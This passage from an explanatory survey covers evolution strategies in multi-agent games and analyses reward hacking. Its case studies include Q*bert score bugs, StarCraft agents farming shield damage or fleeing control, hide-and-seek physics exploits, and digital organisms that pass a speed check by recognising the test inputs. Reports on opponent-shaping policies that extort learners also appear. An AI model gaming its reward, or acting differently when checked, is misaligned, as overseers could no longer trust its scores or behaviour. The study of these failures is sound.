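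Klijn and Eiben tested the coevolutionary ES on eight two-player Atari games, with 200 variants per round and σ = 0.05. Each game had a budget of 200 million frames, which was enough for about 500 rounds and took about six hours on 96 processor cores. Each variant played only one parent, so the results provide no evidence about averaging over several parents. Klijn and Eiben reasoned that an ES needs fewer opponents because each update already averages over all the variants. That averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual games, but not the effect of the parent's peculiarities, because all 200 variants play the same parent. Klijn and Eiben also tested a genetic algorithm, which copies and alters the best policies, and had it play three past winners. Because of the extra games, the same budget allowed only about 160 rounds.

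Klijn and Eiben measured each final policy by having it play 250 games against a player that chose its moves at random. They compared the results with published figures for Ape-X DQN, a gradient-based method that learns the value of each action. Ape-X DQN had trained on 80 million frames per game.

| Game | Random player | Ape-X DQN | Coevolutionary ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball Pong | 0.0 | about 1.0 | 0.0 |
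| Boxing | 0.0 | 80.0 | 0.7 |
| Combat Plane | 0.0 | −2.0 | 2.5 |
| Combat Tank | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Joust | 3,951 | 3,846 | 5,362 |
| Pong | 0.0 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Space War | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Tennis | −3.6 | 22.5 | 6.9 |

The ES did better than Ape-X DQN in three games, with two and a half times as much game data. In Combat Plane and Joust, Ape-X DQN did worse than the random player, so beating it there proves little. Space War is the only game in which the ES beat a baseline that had clearly learned something.

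A random player is a convenient baseline because it never changes, needs no training and allows comparison with published results. It also played no part in the training. But beating it takes little skill. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, scoring 17.6 against random moves gives little idea of how the policy would do against a good player. Klijn and Eiben did not report any games between the ES policies and Ape-X DQN.

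During training, many games ended in stalemate. In Pong, both paddles settled at the same height and the ball bounced between them until time ran out. In Boxing and Combat Tank, neither player moved. A larger σ got the search out of most stalemates, but not those in Boxing and Combat Tank. In Combat Tank, a player has to steer, approach, aim and fire in the right order to score any points.

### One score for a whole team

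Cooperating agents often share a single result. Fan, Theodorou and Reeder (2018), in *Model-Based Stochastic Search for Large Scale Optimization of Multi-Agent UAV Swarms*, trained a simulated swarm of 50 fixed-wing drones to attack a base with 20 quadcopters guarding it. The quadcopters followed a fixed, hand-written policy. They spread out over the base, and when attackers came they targeted the nearest one and fired. The whole swarm received one score:

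J = 10 × (enemy aircraft destroyed) + 50 × (drones that crash into the enemy base) − 0.00001 × (distance from the base at the end)

The last term gives the drones a reason to fly towards the enemy early in training, before they have destroyed anything.

All the drones used the same network, with just over 70,000 parameters. Its inputs included the drone's own state, the states of its five nearest teammates and the positions of up to five enemies. Each round tested 300 variants with σ = 0.02, and training took two days on a machine with 244 threads. The swarm learned to approach in a V formation, then some drones dived into the base while others fought the defenders. The ES did much better than the cross-entropy method, a related search that uses only the best variants. Fan and colleagues suspect that discarding so many variants gives a worse estimate of the gradient.

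A shared score creates a credit assignment problem, which Bouwman (2024), in *Solving multi-agent reinforcements learning problems using Differential Evolution*, defines as the problem of determining how much an agent's own actions contributed to a group's reward. If the swarm scores 200 points, J does not show whether all 50 drones helped or only ten did while the rest circled. An ES doesn't need to determine this when the drones share a network, because it assigns credit to parameters rather than drones, and a change to the network affects all 50 at once.

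Separate networks would make the problem harder. Suppose each drone had one parameter of its own, and the team score rose with slope a in each of them. Leaving out the constant part of the score, one variant would give this estimate for the first drone:

(aε₁ + aε₂ + … + aε₅₀) ε₁

On average this equals a, the correct slope, because the other drones' noise is independent of ε₁ and cancels. But in a single variant, the other 49 terms add a random error with a standard deviation of √49 × a = 7a. Averaging over 300 variants reduces the error to about 0.4a, but with 20 variants it would be about 1.6a, larger than the slope. A drone whose actions made no difference to the score would have a slope of zero, so its parameters would drift.

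Bouwman's thesis tested whether evolutionary search works better on such problems than gradient-based learning. It applied differential evolution, another black-box optimiser, to two small cooperative games. Differential evolution matched the near-optimal scores of value decomposition networks, a gradient-based method that splits the team's value among the agents, but it was limited to networks with few parameters.

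### Perturbing every player at once

Fan and colleagues also trained two drone teams against each other, each with its own network. Each round had 300 simulations, and in each simulation they added one noise vector to the first team's parameters and another to the second team's. Each match therefore gave both searches a score, and each team met 300 slightly different opponents. But a variant can score well just because the noise happened to weaken its opponent.

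The teams soon reached a stalemate in which they destroyed each other and tied. Fan and colleagues describe this as approaching a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Tied scores are weak evidence for that, because a better reply to either team might still exist. The reward rules may also have encouraged mutual destruction, because each team earned 10 points for every enemy aircraft it destroyed and lost no points when its own were destroyed, although the stated goal included keeping losses low. Fan and colleagues suggest that the teams might learn more varied behaviour by also playing past versions of their opponents.

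The savings from perturbing everyone together grow with the number of players. Martin and Sandholm (2022), in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, perturbed one player at a time and held the others fixed. A mirrored pair then takes two evaluations of the game per player, or 40 with 20 players. In later work, Martin and Sandholm, in *Joint-Perturbation Simultaneous Pseudo-Gradient* (2025), add noise to all the players together and use the resulting list of scores to update every one of them:

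gₚ = (1/σ) uₚ(θ₁ + σε₁, θ₂ + σε₂, …) εₚ

With mirrored pairs, this takes two evaluations however many players there are. As with the drones, the estimate works because the other players' noise is independent of εₚ and cancels on average. However, the smoothed score changes slightly, because each player now climbs its average score against opponents whose parameters also vary, rather than its score against their exact current policies. If all the players had the same score, the formula would reduce to the one for the team with separate networks and have the same credit problem.

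Martin and Sandholm compared the two methods on three kinds of auction and a version of the card game Goofspiel, each with 20 players. In an auction of 20 different items, both methods were about equally close to equilibrium after the same number of updates, but the joint method took far less time. Each evaluation of that auction is slow because the program has to find which assignment of items to bidders gives the highest total of bids. The extra error from the other players' noise evidently did little harm with batches of 256.

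### Scoring a policy by its distance from equilibrium

Even when players who update together settle at an equilibrium, each one's fitness is still its own score. Li and Wellman (2021), in *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games*, use a fitness that measures the distance from equilibrium directly. They study auctions in which each bidder knows only what the goods are worth to itself, and a policy turns that value into a bid. If everyone uses the policy s, its regret is the most that one bidder could gain by switching alone:

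regret(s) = max u(s′, s) − u(s, s)

Here u(s′, s) is the average payoff to a bidder who uses s′ while everyone else uses s, and the maximum is over all policies s′. If the regret is zero, s is an equilibrium.

A small calculation shows how much the choice of fitness matters. Two bidders compete for one item, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder values the item at a random amount between 0 and 100, and both bid the same fraction of their value.

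| Fraction of value that both bid | Average payoff to each | Best average payoff from switching alone | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.0 | 40.7 | 10.7 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

If fitness were the payoff when both bidders use the same policy, the search would favour very low bids, which leave more money for both. But low bids are unstable, because a bidder who switched to bidding just over 10 would always win. A search that minimises regret instead moves towards bidding half the value.

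Li and Wellman's method places one ES inside another. The inner search holds s fixed and looks for the policy s′ with the highest u(s′, s). The outer search perturbs s and uses negative regret as fitness. The method takes a lot of computation because every outer variant needs its own inner search. If the inner search misses the best reply, the estimated regret is too low, so the outer search may favour policies whose weaknesses are hard to find. The method recovered the known equilibria of auctions in which the winner pays the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. It did not reproduce the known solution for all-pay auctions, in which losing bidders also pay.

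In some games, no single policy is stable if everyone uses it. For these games, Li and Wellman build up a set of policies. In each round, they assign a probability to every policy in the set, use an ES to find a good reply to opponents who draw from that mixture, and add the reply to the set. They tried equal probabilities and probabilities that formed an equilibrium among the policies found so far. Self-play is the special case in which the newest policy gets all the probability.

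In an auction of five identical goods among five bidders, self-play had a regret of 49.7, the two mixtures had 28.9 and 26.0, and the nested search had 7.6. In another auction, where bidders had to win several time slots to complete a task, the equilibrium mixture did best with 2.5, the nested search had 3.5, and self-play was again worst with 19.1. Self-play tended to cycle between policies without improving. The true regrets could be higher than these estimates, because Li and Wellman looked for better replies only among policies their own runs had produced.

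*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar fitness to search over code. AlphaEvolve rewrites the program that trains the players, and the program's fitness is the negative exploitability of the resulting policies, averaged over the training games.

### Opponents that learn

In the designs so far, the other players keep the same policy while the scorer tests a variant. If they learn between episodes, a variant can also raise its score by influencing what they learn, which is called opponent shaping. A standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In any single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Two ordinary learners, which each treat the other as fixed, usually end up defecting.

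Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, used an ES to train a shaping policy called Shaper. The variant plays a sequence of episodes against a new co-player, which updates its own policy after each one. Fitness is the variant's total return over the whole sequence:

F(θ) = Σₑ J(θ, φₑ)

Here J is the variant's return in episode e, and φₑ is the co-player's parameter vector then, which depends on how the variant played in earlier episodes. Computing a single fitness value therefore requires an entire training run for the co-player. An ES suits this design because it needs no derivatives of the co-player's learning process.

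*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that Khan and colleagues could compare an ES directly with gradient-based training because an earlier shaping method, M-FOS, works with either. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged 15.5 points per episode with an ES and 7.4 with PPO. Shaper, with an ES, averaged 22.4. Its co-player averaged 21.5, far more than the 5.6 that two ordinary learners each earned when playing each other. The M-FOS comparison is good evidence that an ES can have an advantage when the score depends on a long learning process, although PPO was the only gradient-based method tested.

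The same fitness can also reward exploiting the co-player. In the plain iterated prisoner's dilemma, Shaper averaged −0.1 points per step and its co-player −2.8, whereas two ordinary learners got −2 each. The fitness counts only the shaper's own reward, so the search favours extortion wherever it yields more reward than cooperation. In CoinGame, trained shapers could do well by collecting every coin before a beginner reached it, which kept the beginner from learning anything. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a new co-player can still learn against an experienced ordinary player.

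*Leading the Pack* (2023) extended Shaper to larger groups, again with an ES. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group's total welfare peaked when about a third of the players were shapers and fell when there were more. A policy that scores well as a group's only shaper may therefore do worse once others adopt it.

Other evolutionary methods can produce cooperation without a shaper. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 players with a high mutation rate. The populations reached the maximum payoff in three of four social dilemmas with the simpler of two classes of strategies, and in all four with the richer class. The study is from evolutionary game theory and does not use an ES.

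*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends shaping to language models. In one of its games, the shaper averaged 0.99 points per step and its opponent −0.99. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues train a rule that determines how a player changes its policy after each match. During training, they add Gaussian noise, as an ES does, but they add it to the policy changes that the rule produces. They then adjust the rule towards changes that led to higher returns over the rest of a 100-match sequence. The resulting rule had the highest average score in tournaments across five games against established shaping methods.

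Like the designers of an ES, Lee and colleagues had to choose opponents and decide how to share credit. At first, 40% of the training weight went to self-play, 40% to games against ordinary learners, 10% to opponents that almost always cooperated, and 10% to opponents that almost always defected. In self-play, both copies received the average of their two scores, so neither gained by exploiting the other. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, that average is always zero, so self-play contributed nothing to training. Lee and colleagues later added opponents trained specifically to beat the current rule.

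## When a high score counts as an exploit

A policy can earn high fitness by playing well, by getting lucky in its matches, or by collecting points through a flaw in the scorer. To tell these cases apart, someone has to compare the score with the intended objective and find out where the points came from.

### Three conditions

Take two policies, π and π′. Let S be the average fitness that the scorer gives a policy, and V the average value of its play for the intended objective. Let S* be the average fitness it would get if the designers repaired one particular flaw in the scorer. Compared with π, the policy π′ exploits that flaw if all of these hold:

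1. S(π′) > S(π), so π′ has the higher score.
2. V(π′) ≤ V(π), so π′ is no better for the intended objective.
3. S*(π′) ≤ S*(π), so the repair removes the lead.

The pick-up exploit in the flag game meets all three. Let π be a policy that carries all ten flags home for 10 points, and let π′ be the losing policy that scores about 190 by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same two flags. If the designers award points only for the first pick-up of each flag, π still scores 10 but π′ scores 2.

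The result depends on the choice of π. Suppose a new Red policy captures six flags where its predecessor captured five, but also picks up and drops a flag on spare turns. If π is the predecessor, the second condition fails because the new policy plays better. The fair comparison is with the new policy without the pick-up-and-drop behavior. That version also captures six flags but scores less, so the behavior is an exploit even though the new policy plays better than its predecessor.

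Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, distinguishes exploits from side effects, in which a policy achieves the goal but damages something the fitness function doesn't measure. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase on its way to a mess has caused a side effect, while one that makes new messes to earn points for cleaning them is exploiting its score.

### When two scores can disagree

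Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, the usual name for exploits in reinforcement learning. Their definition applies to a pair of reward functions and not to a particular policy. Let J₁ be a policy's average return under the proxy reward and J₂ its average return under the true one. The pair is hackable, relative to a game and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

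J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement under the proxy but is a loss under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is safe because it scores some unequal outcomes the same but never scores a worse outcome above a better one. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values twice as much. The size of the differences in value also matters. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the other rooms 1 and 1.5, a proxy that gives one point for each room is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom,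 worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Safe proxies are rare when policies can vary freely. A policy's average return is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it. Each reward function therefore defines one direction in which behaviour can improve. Unless two reward functions define the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. Suppose the true score in the flag game is the number of captures, and the proxy is that number plus 0.1 points per pick-up. A policy that gives up one capture for 20 extra pick-ups loses 1 true point and gains 1 proxy point.

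Skalse and colleagues prove that when every action probability in a set of policies can vary a little independently of the others, a proxy is safe, meaning it never reverses the true ranking of two policies, only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This still holds when the set is restricted to policies that score almost as well as possible. For a finite set, they find that a useful safe proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the finite-set result, which also requires that the policies' action frequencies not lie on a single line.

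Neither theorem establishes whether a particular proxy is safe for an ES to optimize. A neural network usually has far fewer parameters than the game has situations, so it cannot vary each action probability independently, and the first theorem may not apply. A network that always takes its highest-rated action, as the Atari networks of Chrabaszcz and colleagues did, can produce only finitely many policies in a finite game. The second theorem then guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the one the designers chose may not be safe.

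The definition of hackability is also stricter than the three conditions because it requires the true return to fall, whereas an exploit may leave it unchanged. It is looser because a reward pair can be hackable on account of policies that no search would ever find. Skalse and colleagues emphasise that hackability does not guarantee that hacking will happen.

### Surprising play, luck and poor generalisation

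Some strange behaviour is good play. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, trained with reinforcement learning, used its 37th move to make a kind of play on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes the AlphaGo researcher David Silver, who recalls that some players suspected an operator's mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Its score was based on winning under the ordinary rules of Go, which was also the objective, so the move does not meet the second condition for an exploit.

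Only an investigation can show whether a surprising result is an exploit or a valid solution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolutionary system that produced a set of rules for routing signals. The set seemed too small to work, so Babak Hodjat, who was testing the system, expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation. But the rules gave the right answer in every possible case. The set could be so small because the rules relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

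Experts can disagree about whether a behaviour is an exploit. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm, searched for many different ways for a six-legged robot to walk, including without its feet ever touching the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among valid solutions, while Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit. The gait is an exploit if the aim was ordinary walking, but not if the aim was to find any gait that still works when the legs are damaged.

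Luck is easier to rule out in principle, because S is an average over many games. If a Red policy that usually captures five flags captures eight in one match by luck, its average will fall back toward five as it plays more matches. An exploit raises the average even over many matches, though it may not work in every one.

A policy may also score well in some games and badly in others without any flaw in the scorer. In Breakout, the best ES policy of Chrabaszcz and colleagues opened a hole at the side of the wall and sent the ball through it, a strategy that strong gradient-based policies also use. The same policy soon lost from other starting positions. It earned its points by hitting bricks, as the designers intended, so its losses reflect poor generalisation, not an exploit.

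An exploit is harder to distinguish from poor generalisation when the training games share an accidental pattern. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which evolved neural networks had to learn which objects were safe to eat. Safe and poisonous objects always alternated, and some networks succeeded by ignoring the objects and reversing their last result. This resembles poor generalisation because the networks would fail on any other sequence. It also meets the third condition for an exploit, because the researchers removed the advantage by repairing the scorer to use a random order of objects.

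### Where loopholes lie

Dharna and colleagues divide exploits into two classes. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and the designers have to change it. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment allows something it shouldn't, and the designers have to fix the environment. In a multi-agent game, the environment covers the other three parts of the scorer: the game engine, the opponents and the match program.

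The classes overlap because an exploit usually depends on both the reward and the environment. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a policy trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The designers could have stopped awarding points for the targets or stopped the targets from reappearing, so the loophole can be attributed to either the reward rules or the game.

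*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a definition that fits flaws in a game engine. It holds the reward fixed and compares two versions of the rules that determine what happens after each action. Let T be the rules that the designers have in mind and T′ the rules that the engine follows. The pair is exploitable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

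The definition is meant mainly for simulators learned by neural networks, but it applies to any two versions of a game. Some pairs of versions are harmless. For example, if the reward depends only on the player's action, not the situation, then no engine error can change the ranking of two policies that each repeat a single action. In general, though, engine flaws are harder to exclude than reward flaws. Even for a finite set of policies, a useful imperfect engine that preserves the true ranking may not exist.

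The best-documented cases from games come from several training methods, and only Q*bert involved an ES.

| Case | Training method | Where the loophole lay |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert, baiting an enemy | Canonical ES | Game engine, or reward rules on an earlier explanation |
| Q*bert, blinking platforms | Canonical ES | Game engine |
| Five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe | SANE, another evolutionary method | Opponents' programs and the forfeit rule |
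| StarCraft II, regenerating shields | Gradient-based reinforcement learning | Reward rules |
| StarCraft II, return of control | Gradient-based reinforcement learning | Program that connects the agents to the game |
| Hide-and-seek | Gradient-based reinforcement learning | Design of the arena, then the physics engine |

### Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colours, while enemies chase it. A level is complete when every platform has the right colour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the same canonical ES as in their other Atari games, with 798 variants per round and 1.7 million parameters. Each variant played one game, and its fitness was the game's own point total. A game ended when the player lost its last life or after 100,000 frames. They trained three times, each time for ten hours on 400 processors.

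The search found two exploits. In one, the policy never completes the first level. It waits until an enemy is close and then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, the player receives points for the kill, and the cycle repeats.

The preprint and the published paper explain this differently. In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the player loses a life with each jump but earns enough points from the kill to gain another. If so, the engine works as intended and the loophole is in the reward rules, which give too many points for a kill. According to the published version, the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, which is a known bug in the engine. The behaviour on screen is the same under both explanations, so watching the policy play is not always enough to locate a loophole.

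The baiting is an exploit if the aim is to test how well a method learns Q*bert, because the policy no longer works toward completing levels. Someone who only wants a high total could argue that it is good play, particularly if the preprint's explanation were right.

The other case is more clearly an exploit. The policy completes the first level with a particular sequence of moves, but the game doesn't go on to the second. Instead, the platforms blink, and the player gains points quickly while hopping around, apparently at random. The total reaches nearly a million, whereas Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolls over several times. The same bug appears on an original Atari console, which rules out a fault in the emulator.

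Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the final policy from each run on 30 games that began with a random number of idle moves. The policy that found this bug averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The preprint adds that 22 of the 30 games gave a low score. A short calculation shows that these figures fit together. Suppose eight games each scored H and 22 each scored L. Then

(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

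(H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30) = 433,050

The square root is about 0.442, so H − L is about 979,000, which makes H about 981,000 and L about 2,100. L is a rough estimate, because the low scores probably differed and the other common formula for the standard deviation would raise it to about 6,500. H is close to a million with either formula.

Therefore, no game scored close to the average of 263,242. In a typical game, the policy probably scored less than the best policy from the 2017 form of ES, which got 12,775 points in each of its 30 games. The other two canonical runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, too low for any of their games to have triggered the million-point bug.

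An exploit that fails in most games can still determine how training updates the policy. If the variants in some round triggered the bug as often as the final policy did, about 213 of the 798 would trigger it. Training uses only the 50 highest-scoring variants to compute the next parameter vector, so all 50 would be variants that had triggered the bug.

### A move that crashed the opponents

In 1997, an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students entered conventional search programs. According to Lehman and colleagues, one student entered a neural network trained with SANE, an evolutionary method but not an evolution strategy. The network could choose squares enormously far away, and evolution favoured networks that opened with such a move.

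The move won many games because the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. A board a million squares on each side has a trillion squares, which would take up a terabyte at one byte per square.

The distant move was legal, and the forfeit rule was reasonable for a tournament. The loophole came from combining that rule with opponents that stored every empty square. If they had stored only the occupied squares, the distant move would have wasted a turn, so the advantage meets the third condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the objective. The network succeeded if the student only wanted to win the tournament, but a network that can only crash other programs is useless for playing tic-tac-toe.

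### Two exploits in StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turns the strategy game StarCraft II into 14 small battles for testing cooperation. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. The default reward gives points for damage dealt and enemy units killed as well as for winning. The paper tests only gradient-based reinforcement learning methods.

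Some enemy units have shields that grow back if nobody attacks them for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that policies learned to damage the shields, let them recover and damage them again, even though they could have destroyed the units. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. A policy earns 150 points plus any bonuses for killing the enemy at once, but 500 points for removing its shields ten times and leaving it alive.

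A team could combine the two by attacking the shields for most of the battle and winning just before time runs out. Its win rate would be no lower than a team's that won quickly, so this pair of policies wouldn't meet Skalse and colleagues' definition. The repeated attacks would still be an exploit under the three conditions, because they raise the score without improving the result.

Dharna and colleagues report that the developers patched the exploit. The underlying loophole may remain, since *SMAClite* (2023) describes the StarCraft reward as the health and shield points removed from enemies and notes that regeneration can push the total above its nominal maximum of 20.

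In the other case, the agents received no reward for damage. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the same project, recalls that the reward rose during early experiments and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training program could control them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought competently. The developers stopped this by changing what happened at the boundary.

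In this case the reward matched the official measure, the win rate, and the teams did win. The reward was still a proxy, because the researchers wanted agents that could control the units themselves. Samvelyan and colleagues also closed a similar loophole. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fires back automatically when attacked, so a policy could deal damage by doing nothing. They replaced the allied units with copies that return fire only when an agent orders them to.

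### Hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues (2020) used gradient-based reinforcement learning to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. They hoped that competition would produce inventive uses of these objects. Dharna and colleagues report that the first version had no outer boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it for the rest of the game, and the seekers never saw them. Baker and colleagues responded by enclosing the space and penalising agents that left it.

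The teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later, both sides exploited errors in the physics. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game.

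Riding a box and AlphaGo's 37th move both surprised people and helped to win, but they differ in what the designers regarded as the game. AlphaGo was supposed to master Go, which its rules fully define. Baker and colleagues meant their simulator to stand in for ordinary physics, in which nobody can ride a box by pushing on themselves. If they had wanted the best possible play under the simulator's own physics, riding the boxes would have been good play.

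### Whose fault is an exploit?

William Punch once worked with physicists on an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. According to Lehman and colleagues, the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physicists' model had not ruled this out.

The team's question contains the main argument for blaming the designers. They chose the fitness function, and an ES receives only fitness values, so it cannot disobey them. On this view, the fitness function was already flawed before the search began.

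The usual reply is that nobody can foresee every loophole. Lehman argues that a missing penalty for a side effect could be seen as the researcher's failure, but that trying to anticipate every contingency is often unrealistic and at best tedious. The same difficulty applies to loopholes. People had played Q*bert for decades, yet its original developers, who had worked on another version, had not heard of the million-point bug. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also suggests that some disagreement between proxy and objective is normal when policies can vary widely, however careful the designers are. Lehman and colleagues also warn that an exploit may look obvious only in hindsight.

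The reply is convincing that designers can't foresee every loophole, but that doesn't make the search responsible. It gives designers more reason to examine what the search has found before they trust the score. Dharna and colleagues similarly advise against trusting a new objective, even after extensive testing. In the second StarCraft case, the researchers discovered the problem only because they looked at the agents' behaviour while the reward was still rising.

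These examples don't show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues collected 26, so both sets favour striking cases. Skalse and colleagues cite a more systematic test by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings. Training led to reward hacking in five.

### From one patch to the next

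Fixing one loophole leaves the others in place, so the search moves towards the best score it can still reach, which may come from another exploit. Suppose the designers of the flag game now reward a pick-up only if a different player held the flag last. The two Red players can then take turns dropping the flag for the other to pick up, and collect about 95 points in 190 turns. An ES that continues from its old parameters starts close to this behaviour, because its policy already drops flags all the time.

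The designers might next give one point for the first pick-up of each flag and one for each capture. That ends the loops, but a team that picks up and drops eight different flags scores 8, while a team that captures three flags scores 6. The reward is still hackable, because the team with the higher score has no captures and can't win.

Lehman and colleagues report a real sequence of this kind from Peter Krcah, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design simulated creatures that could jump. Fitness was at first the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by how high their lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures scored almost ten times as much as before. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as they toppled, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

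The same thing happened in the carbon project. After the physicists stopped the atoms from occupying the same point, the algorithm found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Hide-and-seek also fits the pattern, since the enclosed arena exposed the errors in the physics. The order of events in StarCraft is less certain. Dharna and colleagues say the return of control came after the shield exploit was fixed, but Foerster describes it as part of the "first experiments" without reward shaping. In either case, removing the reward for damage would have closed the shield loophole but still allowed the return of control.

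A patch can fail even if it targets the right quantity. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations that made them copy faster. He paused the system after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. The rates still began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs survived. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms now performed them only part of the time, which gave them a chance of looking slow in the test and copying fast afterwards.

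Ofria's third attempt worked. He stopped relying on the separate test and tracked the behaviour he cared about, the copying rate, along each line of descent as the organisms ran. He deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. His earlier repairs had made the test harder to pass by accident, but they still depended on how an organism behaved during the test.

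## Opponents as part of the scorer

Even if the reward rules and game engine contain no errors, the choice of opponents determines which of a policy's strengths earn points and which of its weaknesses lose them.

### Always rock

Suppose a pool of ten rock-paper-scissors opponents has six that always play scissors, three that always play rock and one that always plays paper. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A policy that always plays rock beats six opponents, draws with three and loses to one, so it averages (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5 points, which is the highest score any policy can get against this pool.

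A best response to an opponent or a pool is a policy with the highest possible average score against it. Always playing rock is the best response to these ten players, although the paper player beats it every time. Those defeats lower its average score by only 0.1 points, because only one of the ten plays paper. If the pool had five paper players instead of one, the best response would be always playing scissors.

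An opponent who knew that the policy always plays rock could play paper and win every round. Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent gains in this way:

exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average score of an opponent π′ against the policy π, the maximum is over all opponents, and v is the opponent's score when both sides play at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. For a game like this one, exploitability equals the regret that Li and Wellman used as a fitness for auctions. Exploitability measures weakness in play, whereas an exploit, despite the similar name, depends on a flaw in the scorer.

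| Policy | Average against the pool | Best response to the policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.5 | Paper | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter paper, a quarter scissors | 0.125 | Paper | 0.25 |
| One-third each | 0 | Any move | 0 |
| Always scissors | −0.2 | Rock | 1 |
| Always paper | −0.3 | Scissors | 1 |

If an ES starts from an even mix of rock, paper and scissors and uses its average score against the pool as fitness, it moves towards always playing rock, which raises both its score and its exploitability.

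### Weaknesses of a fixed pool

The same thing happens in larger games, because a small gain against many similar opponents can outweigh a heavy loss to a rare one. Suppose nine of ten Blue teams in the flag game go north first. A Red variant that goes south immediately captures one more flag against each of them but three fewer against the tenth team. Its average rises by 0.6 flags, so the search favours it. The fixed-pool system in Li and colleagues' maritime competition likewise won far fewer games against new opponents than against those in its training pool.

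Designers could instead use a policy's worst result against any member of the pool as its fitness. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mix would then score highest, because every other policy loses on average to at least one of the ten players. This works only because the pool contains all three moves. Without the paper player, the highest-scoring policy would play rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. It would gain an average of a third of a point per round against every member of the pool, but lose an average of two-thirds of a point per round to a new opponent who played paper.

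### Going in circles

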